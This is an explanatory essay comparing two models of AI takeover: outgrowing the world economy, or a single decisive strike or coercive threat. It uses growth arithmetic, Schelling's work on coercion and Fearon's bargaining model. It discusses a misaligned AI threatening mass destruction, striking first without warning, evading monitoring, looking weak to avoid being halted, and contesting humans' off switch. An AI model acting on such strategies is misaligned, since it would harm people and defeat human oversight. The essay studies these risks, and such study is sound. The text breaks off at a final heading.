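# Does an AI takeover require lasting control, or only one decisive strike or threat?

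## What are the two models of an AI takeover?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more AI systems gain the power to decide the main course of events against human wishes, and humans cannot reverse it. The worry is mostly about misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their makers did not intend and would reject. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) calls much the same event "loss of control". Its glossary defines this as humanity losing its ability to steer the future, as distinct from somebody losing control of a particular system. An office program that deletes the wrong files and can't be stopped is out of control only in the second sense.

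Writers disagree more about how a takeover would happen. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) surveys what experts have said. Their scenarios range from a single system that cooperates for a while and then suddenly turns hostile, to people handing over one economic or political function after another until AI systems run everything that matters.

A misaligned AI that commanded 0.1% of world output would have resources equal to about 1/250 of the American economy, since the United States produces about a quarter of world output. What would it still lack to take over?

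On the competition model, an AI takes over by gaining more resources or productive power than the rest of the world combined. An AI with 0.1% of the world economy would therefore have to outgrow everyone else put together. The economist Robin Hanson is the best-known defender of this view. On the decisive-act model, an AI can take over with one disabling strike or one coercive threat, whatever its share of the economy. The same small AI may then need only a weapon, or a threat that people believe. The researcher Carl Shulman has described a takeover in which AIs use the threat of mass destruction as leverage.

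### What the competition model asks for

Some arithmetic shows how much the competition model demands. It comes from Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a self-described speculative essay about countries, though the formula works for any actor. The essay assumes that once AI can do all kinds of work, an economy can turn output into more labour, and that labour into more output, so that bigger economies grow faster. In symbols:

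Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is starting output, t is time and k is a constant that captures how well an economy turns its size into growth. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, and the curve goes vertical at t = 1/(kY₀). (No real economy gets there. The formula describes the stretch before physical limits bite.)

Now suppose the AI starts with 1 unit of output and the rest of the world with 999, and the rest trade freely among themselves so that they grow as one bloc. If k is the same for both, the bloc reaches the vertical part of its curve in 1/999 of the time the AI needs, so the AI's share shrinks. To increase its share from this starting point, the AI would need a k more than 999 times as large as the bloc's.

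Forethought concludes that a leading country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world, if the other countries trade with each other. The leader must also stop them from copying its technology, and Forethought treats copying as the most serious objection to the whole idea. It estimates that Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the industrial revolution. The same increase would take our AI from 0.1% of world output to 0.8%.

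This doesn't prove that an AI couldn't take over through growth. It might have a private, well-guarded way of growing that is far better than everyone else's. But under the model it would need a very large advantage, and an AI that succeeded would already be running most of the world's production, so it would have little left to seize.

### Taking, and making someone give

The decisive-act model starts from the observation that destroying things is easier than creating them. Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on bargaining and nuclear strategy, made the point in the preface to *Arms and Influence* (1966), which Isegoria's *The power to hurt is a kind of bargaining power* (2026) quotes. A delinquent with a box of matches can burn down in an hour a house that took years of labour to build, and twenty billion dollars spent on nuclear arms can destroy more than the same sum in foreign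 investment can create. So an actor's share of output, which the competition model uses as its yardstick, is a poor guide to the damage it could do. Having 0.1% of world output isn't enough to threaten the world, though, since dozens of countries produce more than that and have no weapon capable of it.

Destruction can serve a takeover in two ways. A disabling strike is an attack that removes the other side's ability to resist, with no demand attached. A coercive threat is a promise to inflict harm unless the target meets a demand. This distinction follows Schelling's, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, between brute force, which overcomes an opponent's strength, and the power to hurt, which exploits what the opponent wants and fears. Schelling gives the example of an arrest. An officer who disables a man with a blow is using brute force. To get the man to jail without carrying him, the officer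 uses the power to hurt, through a "come-along" hold that is painful unless the man walks.

Brute strength counts only relative to the strength on the other side, and opposing strengths can cancel out, so the AI with 0.1% would have to pit that against the other 99.9% to win a contest of strength. Harm doesn't cancel out in this way, because when two parties can each hurt the other badly, neither one's suffering reduces the other's. The prospect of retaliation may well make a threat less believable, though. An AI that relies on hurting people therefore needs to be able to do enough harm, and people need to believe that it will.

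Schelling thought that technology had changed whether military victory or coercion comes first. In the two world wars, armies generally had to beat the opposing army before they could do anything decisive to the people behind it, so threats against civilians became most effective during surrender and occupation. Nuclear weapons let a state do enormous harm without winning first. This makes the decisive-act model plausible, because an attacker may be able to coerce an opponent it can't outfight or outproduce.

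The same weapons might also favour a strike. Schelling compares the two sides to gunfighters in a Western town. Each can certainly kill the other, but only the slower one dies. If a weapon can destroy the opponent's ability to shoot back, whoever fires first has the advantage. Schelling presents this as one possibility, alongside the opposite one in which the weapons survive attack and nobody gains by hurrying.

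Brute force, Schelling says, "can only accomplish what requires no collaboration". It can expel people or exterminate them, but it can't get them to repair a turbine. After a disabling strike, an AI would therefore have to rely on itself and its machines. A threat can keep people working, but only if they would rather comply than suffer the harm, and the AI would rather have their compliance than carry out the threat. An AI that simply wanted humans gone would have no bargain to offer, so only a strike would be useful to it.

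(The vocabulary has never been popular with the people it describes. According to *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for practitioners, military professionals hear blackmail in the word "coercion" and like "brute force" no better.)

### Deterrence and compellence

A threat can be used for deterrence, which aims to stop someone from acting, or for compellence, which aims to make someone act or give something up. Schelling proposed the word "compellence" in *The Art of Commitment* because English had no good word for it. If I park my car across your path to deter you from driving on, I can sit there indefinitely, and you decide whether to collide. A landlord who turns off the water and electricity to compel a tenant to leave has to start something unpleasant, keep it going until the tenant leaves, and then stop.

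Schelling thought compellence was harder than deterrence. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, and "do nothing" is an easy instruction to understand. A compellent threat needs a deadline and has to make clear how much the target must give up. The target will also want to know that giving way won't lead to further demands. Whether a threat works depends heavily on whether people believe it and whether they believe that complying will spare them.

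Deterrence can let an AI survive without taking over. "Leave my computers alone, or else" is deterrence if nobody has started interfering with them yet. If engineers are already shutting them down, the AI is demanding that they stop, and Schelling noted that a threat to make someone stop has much of the character of compellence. Suppose the deterrent threat works perfectly, so the AI is safe with 0.1% of world output, and humans still decide nearly everything else. That isn't a takeover, but it could become one in two ways. The AI might go on to compel governments to hand over factories or obey its orders. Or it might use its safety to grow, in which case the threat has given it time to take over through competition. Real scenarios can mix the two models, and arguments about them go wrong when people assume that a threat that can prevent interference can also force obedience.

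### When is an advantage decisive?

The contest is effectively over once an actor has what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage. His 2014 definition, which Forethought quotes, is "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". An actor could have this advantage and never use it, and the definition doesn't specify where the advantage comes from. Forethought treats military dominance as the obvious route and outgrowing others economically as another, so both models can lead to a decisive strategic advantage.

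Bostrom used a separate word, "singleton", for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent threats to its own supremacy and effectively control the main features of its domain. Amadori and colleagues cite that definition too. Distinguishing the two seems logically right to me, because the advantage is a means, while continuing control is a feature of the world order it might produce.

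Later definitions tend to combine the two models. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, adopt a definition from forthcoming work by Coates that requires the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and "to sustain that position indefinitely". Barnett and Scher require a superiority that no other actor can effectively challenge, which suggests that it lasts but doesn't explicitly say so. Amadori and colleagues describe an actor that can neutralise its adversaries quickly and with little loss to itself, then maintain an unassailable order. They say it might use this advantage by threatening or by fighting.

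By contrast, Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* defines a state as having the advantage if it can disable all other states' nuclear arsenals at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return. The definition has no condition about economic share or what happens the following year.

Whether takeover requires lasting control depends partly on which of these definitions is used. It does if a decisive advantage must last indefinitely, but one strike is enough if the AI only has to disarm every rival. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a scenario and still disagree about whether the AI in it had a decisive advantage.

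Both definitions have problems. Patell and Guest discuss rivals who believe that an American advantage would be only temporary, but on their own definition a temporary advantage isn't decisive. Perhaps they are using the term loosely there, but the slip suggests that people need a word for overwhelming superiority that might not last. Pimpale's definition has a problem only when it is applied to an AI instead of a state. A state that disarms its rivals already has a government, a territory and a workforce it can use to exploit the result, while an AI with 0.1% of world output may have very little of that.

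On any of these definitions, a state can be far ahead without having the advantage. Patell and Guest point out that it would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, and they report that Coates thinks powerful AI is unlikely to make this possible. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace similarly argues in an interview with 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence stops even technologically very powerful states from simply imposing their political preferences on weaker ones. These arguments are about states, and an AI may have more or less to lose from retaliation, depending on what it needs to keep running.

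### Two senses of "requires sustained control"

An AI takeover must be something humans cannot reverse, but an outcome can be irreversible without ongoing control. If an AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to reverse the outcome or to be controlled. If it ruled living people by threat, the takeover would be irreversible only for as long as the threat held.

Sustained control is the continuing ability to direct people, territory and production after winning power. The claim that a takeover requires it can mean that an AI needs such control to win power, or that it needs such control to keep and use power. The first claim is true under the competition model, where an AI wins by coming to command most of the world's production and holding on to it while its lead grows, but false under the decisive-act model. The decisive-act model alone doesn't settle the second claim, which depends on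 what the AI wants and how much of that requires human help.

Schelling illustrates the difference between the two with an ancient case. Xenophon, the Greek soldier and historian, served in Asia Minor under a Persian commander whose troops had dispersed the enemy's soldiers and occupied their land. The commander had won, but he wanted the inhabitants to submit, and that still depended on their decision. He burned the villages and sent prisoners into the hills to tell them that unless they came down and submitted, he would destroy their crops too and they would starve.

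How long such a hold must last depends on the demand. Schelling observed that when compliance takes time, as with tribute paid over years or continued good behaviour, the threatener needs a pledge, a hostage, or a threat that can be repeated. A government can sign a surrender in an afternoon, but keeping power stations running for an AI's benefit takes people who turn up every day. The threat has to keep working on them, or the AI needs another way to run the stations.

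## Why would an AI have to outgrow the world economy?

Robin Hanson's case for the competition model grew out of a long argument with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that AI might destroy humanity. In 2008 they debated a scenario called "foom", in which one AI improves itself so quickly that it leaves everyone else behind. Hanson thought this was much less likely than Yudkowsky did. In 2017 he said foom was still the main reason for society as a whole to worry about AI. He thought a firm that lost control of an ordinary AI would bear much of the loss itself, and that everyone else already had ways of dealing with firms that cause harm.

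Laid out as premises, with the fifth drawn from his other statements, the argument runs like this:

1. Firms, cities and nations are more powerful than individual people, and in Hanson's view smarter, yet they mostly stay under control.
2. Outsiders keep them in line through law, competition, social norms and politics, without knowing their motives in detail or approving each action in advance.
3. The same methods will work on a rogue AI, or on the firm that lost control of it, as long as the rest of the world is stronger.
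4. The rest of the world will keep improving, because rival firms will have AIs of their own.
5. Innovations are usually small, so one AI is unlikely to pull far ahead of all its rivals.
6. An AI therefore takes over only if it becomes more powerful than the rest of the world put together, and that probably won't happen.

The methods of control are familiar. People who think a firm has harmed them can sue it, its owners and its managers, or stop dealing with it. Bystanders can shun it, which earns them credit with their associates. Political coalitions can shut it out and turn government policy against it. Hanson grants that these methods sometimes fail, citing wars, revolutions, theft and lies. But no organisation has yet destroyed the world, and small organisations survive among much larger ones that could take them over by force.

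Hanson says that if an AI became stronger than everyone else combined, law and politics might fail to restrain it. But his conclusion also requires that a weaker AI couldn't escape restraint, and he gives no separate argument for this, perhaps because it seemed obvious.

In a foom, a small team finds a big improvement to its AI's design. The improved AI helps the team find further improvements, while other teams make much less progress. Before long the AI is better than the rest of the world at one key task, perhaps innovating or stealing. It uses that ability to gather resources until it outweighs everyone else. The whole process takes somewhere between hours and months. Hanson stresses that one small team has to pull ahead of everybody, including the other teams with smart machines. He says it isn't enough for machines to soon become much smarter than people, or for a world full of smart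 machines to grow very fast.

### Are innovations usually small?

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, Hanson gave evidence on how "lumpy" progress is, meaning how much of it comes in big jumps. He said that in every academic field, the few most-cited papers account for a relatively small part of all citations. He also described a record of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800. Its speed and efficiency rose fairly smoothly, and the biggest jumps made up a small part of the total gain. He added that big ideas tend to need many small matching ones before they work, which makes progress smoother still. He agreed that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, was a lump, but he didn't think it was out of line with the previous 70 years of computing.

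The locomotive record shows how much the world's best engine improved, but foom depends on how far the leading builder is ahead of the next one. If the best engine seldom improves in large jumps, a single invention will seldom give anyone a huge lead. But a team could still gain one from many small inventions that it kept to itself, and an AI that sped up its own research might do that.

Hanson's later statements keep the same threshold. In 2022, according to *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk*, he wrote that foom would require "a quite unusual lumpiness" and pointed out that current machine learning systems were close to each other in ability. Hanson (2023) restated his whole position in *AI risk, again*. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply by someone who shares Yudkowsky's worries, quotes it at length. Hanson still describes an AI that explodes from tiny to "more powerful than the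 entire rest of the world put together". The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years, and he expects it to start doubling every few months or faster sometime in the next few centuries, probably because of AI, but he thinks the world will mostly speed up together.

By 2023 Hanson had added more conditions. The AI also had to keep other firms from using its key innovation during the explosion, manage enormous internal coordination problems, and be an agent with its own plans instead of a tool. In a later debate he broke the scenario into seven conditions, such as that the AI's values had changed and that nobody had noticed in time to stop it. If the seven conditions were independent and each had even odds, their joint probability would be about 0.8%. His opponent objected that they aren't independent, since an AI that had become vastly more capable and had hostile aims would probably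 evade monitoring too. That seems right, and it matters a great deal, because if conditions with even odds always occurred together, their joint probability would be 50%.

History also only partly fits premise 5. Hanson wrote in 2023 that in the three great transitions, to humans, to farming and to industry, large parts of the world took off together, and no tiny part suddenly exterminated the rest. *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand*, a discussion of his post, includes a reply that each transition did begin in a tiny part of the world. The reply's estimates are a few thousand individuals in East Africa for the first humans, between 100,000 and a million people in Mesopotamia for the first farmers, and a few million people in Britain for the first industrial population.

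Not all of these cases count against Hanson. Other countries copied British industry, as his fourth premise would predict, and Britain never came close to half of world output. But the other early human species had no chance to copy anything, and they survive only in some shared genes.

### Ten doublings

It's possible to work out how long the AI with 0.1% of world output would take to match everyone else. For every unit it produces, the rest of the world produces 999, and ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024. So the AI needs about ten doublings relative to the rest. If *s* is its starting share, *a* is the time its output takes to double and *w* is the time the rest of the world's output takes to double, then

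time to parity = log₂((1 − s)/s) ÷ (1/a − 1/w)

The second bracket is the number of doublings the AI gains on the rest of the world each year. An AI that doubles every year while the rest of the world doubles every 20 years gains 0.95 doublings a year.

| AI's output doubles every | Rest of the world's output doubles every | Time to parity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 20 years | about 10 months |
| 1 year | 20 years | about 10.5 years |
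| 1 year | 2 years | about 20 years |
| 1 year | 14 months | about 70 years |
| 1 year | 1 year | never |

Whether and when an AI catches up with the world economy depends mostly on how much faster it grows and how long it can sustain that difference. Its starting size matters less. An AI with a millionth of world output would need about twenty doublings, compared with about ten for an AI with 0.1%, so starting a thousand times smaller only doubles the wait. Hanson's "hours to months" would take extraordinary growth, because to reach parity in six months, the AI with 0.1% of world output would have to double its output about every eighteen days.

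The gap is hard to keep open because an AI that grows by trading helps its customers grow. If it sells better medicines or factory designs, the buyers get richer too, and the rest of the world economy speeds up from doubling every 20 years towards doubling every two. Hanson made much the same point in the later debate, saying that small parts of the world find it hard to grow much faster than the whole because they grow mainly by trading with it.

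(All this counts power in units of output. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thinks that GDP is the wrong measure.)

### Could a quarter of the world outgrow the rest?

The calculation above gives each side a fixed doubling time. Forethought considers growth that speeds up as an economy gets bigger, which makes a head start far more valuable. Suppose one country's output is 50% larger than another's and both grow at 3% a year. The leader is about 14 years ahead. If both follow the same accelerating path, the leader stays 14 years ahead. Once output doubles every two years, that lead equals seven doublings, so the leader's economy is 128 times as large as the other's.

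Trade prevents this for any country with less than half of world output. If the United States, which has a quarter of world output, stopped trading while everyone else traded freely, it would face a single bloc with 75%. Under Forethought's growth formula, the US share would fall to about 17% by the time the bloc's output had doubled. By the time the bloc had grown tenfold, the US share would be less than 5%, although US output would have risen by more than 40%.

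Forethought doubts that a country could trade its way to a majority of the world economy if its share shrinks whenever it refuses to trade. Such a country has too little leverage to demand terms that would make it dominant, and the other countries can offer an obvious fair deal that keeps everyone's share the same.

A leader therefore needs another way to get above half of world output. Forethought thinks the United States might do so through its lead in AI. If American output rose eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, as Britain's once did, the American share would reach about 72%. That comparison seems generous to me, because Britain's share rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900, and an eightfold rise from 1% leaves far more of the world to trade with than one from 25%. A coalition looks easier, since the United States and its allies already produce slightly more than half of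 world output.

Producing more than half of the world's output wouldn't make a country self-sufficient. Chipmaking, for instance, depends on work done in several countries. Forethought supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third, which would leave the leader with the same share as before and still on course to outgrow the rest. But this assumes that the damage falls equally on both sides. If the leader lost more than its rivals, its share might drop below half, and it might lose the advantage that led it to cut off trade.

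Copying remains the bigger problem. In Forethought's example, American AI systems instruct workers in existing German factories on how to build advanced robots. American firms compete fiercely for this lucrative business, but the robots end up in Germany, where people can take them apart and the government can tax the profits. To stop its technology from spreading, the American government would have to ban many of its own companies' most profitable sales.

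Members of a successful coalition would also have reason to worry about each other. Among 100 people with equal economies, 51 could trade only with each other and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to form the first coalition. Forethought thinks a shared ideology could hold a coalition together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from splitting off.

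Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a concerted effort to prevent copying. It is unsure whether any country would do this. It also suggests that a temporary leader could make its position permanent by claiming resources in space, because less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.

### One company, or one AI

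An AI with 0.1% of world output looks more like a company than a country, a case Forethought discusses in an appendix. A company is easier to coordinate than a country, so it can more easily turn down sales that would help its rivals catch up. Suppose one company gets so far ahead that its AIs do nearly all of the world's useful thinking. It would still need machines to do physical work, and the rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, far more than the company could buy.

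The company would therefore have to build machines that build more machines. Nine doublings would turn $1 trillion of machines into $512 trillion. In Forethought's scenario, the company has nine months before other companies match its AI, so its machines must double every month. The appendix gives a rough guess of about a year for the initial doubling time, and at that rate nine doublings would take nine years. According to a later note, the nine months should be counted from when the AI has finished rapidly improving its own software, which makes success more plausible. Forethought concludes that one company could outgrow the world but probably won't.

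Some readers of the essay thought it made copying look too easy. One argued that human engineers elsewhere would still need months or years to work out how a new product works, and that if the leader's technology advanced at 100 times the normal speed, the product would be obsolete by then. At that speed, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of ordinary progress. The author replied that engineers elsewhere would have powerful AI too, and that AI should speed up copying as much as it speeds up invention.

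Their disagreement comes down to how good everyone else's AI would be during those six months. If it's nearly as good as the leader's, copying works and Hanson's fourth premise holds. If others have no comparable AI, the leader could keep growing much faster than they do for as long as its lead lasts. The author ended up thinking a single company's success was more plausible than he had supposed, though he would still bet against it.

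The reader who thought that copying would be slow gave a very optimistic account of growth, but even he assumed that nobody would attack the leader or impose a severe embargo. He also thought that a leader on Earth would eventually have to use its economic advantage to conquer territory, or the others would catch up.

### What Hanson says about force

Forethought explicitly sets aside whether a country could win by fighting and whether others would fight to stop it from getting ahead. Sam Winter-Levy raised nuclear deterrence with the essay's author, writing that the United States can't dominate Russia or North Korea, even though its economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's. The author agreed that this was an oversight. Another reply was that an economic lead large enough to outgrow the world would probably bring the technology to disable a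 rival's nuclear weapons.

Winter-Levy's examples are a problem for Hanson too. If North Korea can resist a country whose economy is 1,000 times larger, then greater resources aren't always enough to restrain a weaker actor. Hanson's methods of control all rely on punishment, and a weak organisation that can do terrible damage can retaliate. But North Korea doesn't rule even South Korea, so its case shows that a small actor can escape control without showing that it can take over.

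Hanson partly accounts for force, because he names theft as one of the two tasks at which an AI might beat the rest of the world. Theft closes a gap more efficiently than growth does. An AI with 1 unit against 999 would have to produce another 998 to draw level, even if the rest of the world didn't grow, but it would have to steal only 499, because each stolen unit also makes the other side poorer.

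He also compares the AI's advantage to the one that the atomic bomb would have given its inventors, had they possessed "enough other supporting resources" to conquer the world with it. He doesn't develop this bracketed remark, but the condition shows that he had considered a decisive weapon and didn't believe it was enough. In a 2023 passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson similarly says that some AI ventures will occasionally suffer something like a coup, but that humans as a whole will be fine if each venture is only a small part of the world. I think he believes that force depends on resources. Some history supports this view, since the United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and didn't take over the world.

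A team that wanted to use a bomb to take over might need aircraft, bases, more bombs and an army of occupation. Those cost a great deal, but Hanson's remark doesn't imply that "enough" of them would cost more than half of world output. If 2% of world output were enough to make a decisive weapon usable, the AI with 0.1% would need only a little over four relative doublings instead of ten. If it could already deliver the weapon and get what it wanted by using it, it wouldn't need to grow at all.

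Destruction can even satisfy Hanson's own test. An AI becomes more powerful than the rest of the world either by growing or by making the rest of the world smaller, and ten halvings of everyone else's output have the same effect on the ratio as ten doublings of its own. If an attack destroyed 99.9% of other people's output and left the AI's untouched, the AI would be level with the survivors without having grown. (An AI that depended on other people's chips and electricity would of course lose much of its own output as well.)

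*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* makes a related objection to Hanson's use of growth trends. It argues that knowing past economic transitions took decades doesn't help us work out whether a 100-megaton bomb on New York would kill everyone on Earth, because that depends on what the bomb does. A reply beneath the post points out that the post offers no other basis for estimating how fast AI will advance. Both points seem fair. Growth trends are relevant to how soon an AI might acquire dangerous capabilities and whether rivals would have them too, but not to how much damage those capabilities would do.

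### With force and without it

If nobody can use force, Hanson's argument is strong. An AI with 0.1% of world output could become dominant only if its output doubled ten times relative to everyone else's. It would have to keep growing much faster than they do and stop them from copying whatever made that possible. Anyone who predicts a takeover by growth has to explain where this advantage comes from and why it lasts.

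It's hard to exclude force from only one side, though. Hanson relies on law to restrain a rogue AI, and a court order means little unless somebody can seize the computers or cut off the power. Once force is allowed to humans, the argument needs a reason why an AI couldn't use it as well. (Economists often say that war costs more than trade, but that's a reason why an AI might not want to fight.)

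An AI that can use force does not necessarily have to outgrow the world economy. But a small AI might be unable to get a powerful enough weapon, others might disarm it first, or it might fail to turn the damage into control. Hanson's point about rivals still partly applies, because other AIs might help detect an attack or defend against it. But copying the leader helps rivals less than it does in an economic race. A country can grow as fast as the leader by copying its factories, but copying its weapon lets the country threaten retaliation without making it any better at stopping an attack.

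## Does economics rule out a violent takeover?

Another economic argument against a violent takeover grants from the start that an AI could use force, and concludes that it would usually have something better to do. Matthew Barnett, who works at Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI systems, has made this case in essays and online debates. (He isn't the Barnett who co-wrote *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*.)

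Barnett compares two plans for an AI whose goals differ from ours. It could try to conquer the world and take everyone's property, or it could sell its labour, obey the law, get very rich and spend the money on whatever it likes, such as making paperclips. Conquest might fail, and people would then punish the AI or switch it off. Somebody might also discover the plot in advance, and each ally the AI recruits makes that more likely. War also destroys property the winner would want. So Barnett thinks an AI could do well by compromising even if it didn't share human values. In the future he sketches, humans start out with a lot of capital and live comfortably on their property and on state benefits.

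Barnett argues that even if these risks shrink as the AI gets stronger, the advantage of conquest can shrink too. An AI that could easily seize the world could probably also earn a fortune in it, so its reason to fight depends on how much more it would get by conquering than by compromising. If it expects to own 99% of everything through trade, conquest can add only 1%. A war that costs it 2% would then not be worth fighting, even if victory were certain.

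Barnett doesn't regard this as a guarantee. He puts the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at around 5%, if AI transforms the world this century. He also expects AIs to respect a norm against robbing the old and weak, because newer models will make them obsolete too. That norm seems like poor protection against an AI that could take over alone, since it would then decide whether anyone built its successors.

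### A lottery that both sides pay to enter

Political scientists have a standard model of why war is wasteful. James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treats a war as a lottery with an entry fee. Let the prize be worth 1 and stand for whatever is in dispute, in this case control of the world's resources. If the two sides fight, the AI wins the whole prize with probability p and otherwise gets nothing. Fighting costs the AI *a* and humans *h*, in the same units. A war is then worth

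AI: p − a

humans: 1 − p − h

Suppose the two sides settle instead, and the AI takes a share x. The AI prefers this to war if x is more than p − a. Humans keep 1 − x, which they prefer to war if x is less than p + h. So any AI share between p − a and p + h is better than war for both sides. The width of this range is a + h, the two sides' combined losses from war.

If p = 0.3, a = 0.1 and h = 0.2, war is worth 0.2 to the AI and 0.5 to humans, and the fighting destroys the remaining 0.3. Any settlement that gives the AI between 0.2 and 0.5 leaves both sides better off than war. A higher p moves this range upwards but doesn't close it, so even an AI that was nearly certain to win would prefer some deal to a war, which supports Barnett's argument.

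Fearon needs three assumptions for this result. The two sides must know that there is some true probability of victory, they must not enjoy gambling, and they must be able to divide the prize. He finds none of these very demanding. Side payments can make most disputes divisible, and Mafia families have apparently held lotteries for construction contracts to avoid fighting over them. He thinks few leaders have had a taste for all-or-nothing gambles, with Hitler as a possible exception. It's harder to be confident that an AI would lack that taste, because its attitude to risk might be an accident of its training. An AI that put no value on anything short of total control would also reject any division of the prize.

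The AI's share of world output doesn't appear in any of these formulas. If an AI with 0.1% of world output had a 30% chance of winning everything, it could refuse any settlement that gave it less than 20% of everything, which is 200 times what it started with. Reaching p = 0.3 would be the hard part for such a small AI, but under this model it wouldn't have to outgrow the world before it could take much of it.

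### Fighting before the balance shifts

Now suppose everyone expects the AI's chance of winning to rise from 0.3 to 0.9 before the two sides divide the prize. The AI could then get 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 by fighting, so it would accept nothing less, and humans could expect at most 0.2. Humans would get 0.5 by fighting now, so they may start a war at once, even though it destroys 0.3 of the prize.

Humans might not get the 0.2 by waiting. With p at 0.9, a war would have negative value for them (1 − 0.9 − 0.2 = −0.1), so they would give up everything to avoid one. In Fearon's version, the rising side makes the demands, so here it could demand everything.

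Both sides would prefer a deal to a war. The AI could promise to take only 0.4 once it is strong, which would leave humans with 0.6 and give the AI twice what it would get from a war now. But when its chance of winning reaches 0.9, it can break the promise and demand 0.8. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. Humans fight because the AI can't guarantee that it will keep its promise, even though both sides know the odds.

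Smaller shifts can have the same effect. Even if humans could count on the best possible terms later, they would do better to fight now whenever the AI's chance of winning was about to rise by more than a + h. In the example, that means a rise from 0.3 to above 0.6. Smaller losses from war would lower this threshold, so if each side lost only 0.01, a rise of just over 0.02 would be enough.

The AI may not be able to pay humans enough in advance to stop them from fighting. Suppose the prize is an annual income, and each year's income counts for 10% less than the previous year's. If the first year's income is worth 1, the whole stream is worth 10, so fighting now is worth 5 to humans. The AI could hand over the entire first year's income. From the second year, when the AI is strong, humans can expect at most a fifth of the remaining 9, or 1.8. They'd get at most 2.8 in total, much less than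 the 5 from fighting now.

The weakening side in this story may attack even if it doesn't expect an invasion. Fearon says it attacks because "it fears the peace it will have to accept" later. He cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war.

Humans could also stop anyone from building stronger AI instead of starting with bombs. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models this choice. ("Mutualism", in biology, is a relationship that benefits both partners.) In the model, humans can halt AI development after a first period, and they do so whenever the next agreement would leave them worse off than the current one. Halting sometimes loses an opportunity that would have benefited both sides. A binding promise from the AI would prevent that loss, but it would have to bind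 an AI that might later outthink whoever enforced it, so Mohseni recommends making such arrangements while humans still have leverage. Humans would also need to see the shift in power coming, but if they halt any AI that looks strong, even a well-meaning AI may gain by looking weak.

Uncertainty about the shift can make waiting more attractive. Suppose humans don't know whether p will rise to 0.9 or stay at 0.3, but expect the best possible terms in either case. They'd get 0.2 if p rises and 0.8 if it doesn't. Waiting then beats fighting as long as the chance of a rise is below one half. Patell and Guest make a similar point about states. They think the United States would struggle to reassure rivals who were sure it would gain a decisive advantage and use it against them. If rivals were unsure, promises of restraint might be enough to keep them from starting a preventive war.

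### Bad information and first strikes

The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *Will AI and humanity go to war?* (2025) that such failures are especially likely between humans and AIs. AI systems improve as developers add data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly, and AIs may help to build better AIs. These advances could shift the balance of power between humans and AIs faster than it has shifted between states.

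Some of the obvious compromises would shift the balance of power between humans and AIs. If they negotiate over whether humans keep an off switch, whichever side gives way becomes weaker in every later negotiation. The same is true of an agreement about whether an AI may improve itself. Goldstein compares these disputes to the one over the Golan Heights, where whoever holds the high ground gains a military advantage.

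He also expects the two sides to disagree about who would win. If the AI puts its chance of winning at 0.7 and humans put the AI's chance at 0.3, the AI will demand a share of at least 0.6 and humans will concede at most 0.5. The 0.4 gap between their estimates is larger than the 0.3 they would together lose by fighting, so no deal is acceptable to both. The odds are hard to estimate because an AI's test scores don't show how likely it is to win a war, and humans and AIs have never fought one. Weapons designed to kill people may do nothing to software. Some people may also refuse to take an AI seriously as an opponent and put their own chance of winning at 1.

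Talking doesn't always help two sides avoid a war. Fearon writes that before its war with Russia in 1904, Japan couldn't convince the Russians that its army was any good. The Russians had no reason to believe announcements, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. An AI with a secret weapon would have the same difficulty. To threaten humans with the weapon, the AI would have to reveal something about it, and humans might then find a defence. That gives the AI a reason to strike without warning.

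Striking first can also be an advantage. Suppose the AI wins with probability 0.5 if it attacks first but only 0.1 if humans do. The AI needs a share of at least 0.4 to give up its surprise attack, while humans will concede at most 0.3 because they could launch their own. Some deals would still be better for both sides than war, but under any deal, at least one side would gain by breaking it.

Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been this large. European leaders in July 1914 believed strongly in attacking first, yet they had lived in peace with the same weapons for years. He thinks such advantages mostly make other disputes harder to settle. But if either side could disable the other by moving first, the AI would be certain to win if it moved first and certain to lose if its opponent did, and no deal would be stable unless war were ruinous. The bargaining model therefore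 gives the least reason to expect peace in one of the situations that the decisive-act model describes.

Goldstein still worries about how far a war would go once it had begun. States often limit their wars by stopping at a conspicuous line, such as a river, a border or the custom of not using nuclear weapons. Each side respects the line partly because the other could cross an equivalent one. An AI may have no civilians, cities or territory, so humans would have nothing comparable to spare or to threaten. Goldstein suggests giving AIs a territory of their own, perhaps Antarctica. He also adapts an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, a published list of what would be destroyed in return for each attack, which might match each human city to a cluster of computers.

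All of this concerns AIs with roughly human-level power. Goldstein leaves out much stronger ones because conflict harms the stronger side less as the gap in power widens, so no theory of bargaining is needed to explain why they might attack humans.

### Would legal rights keep the peace?

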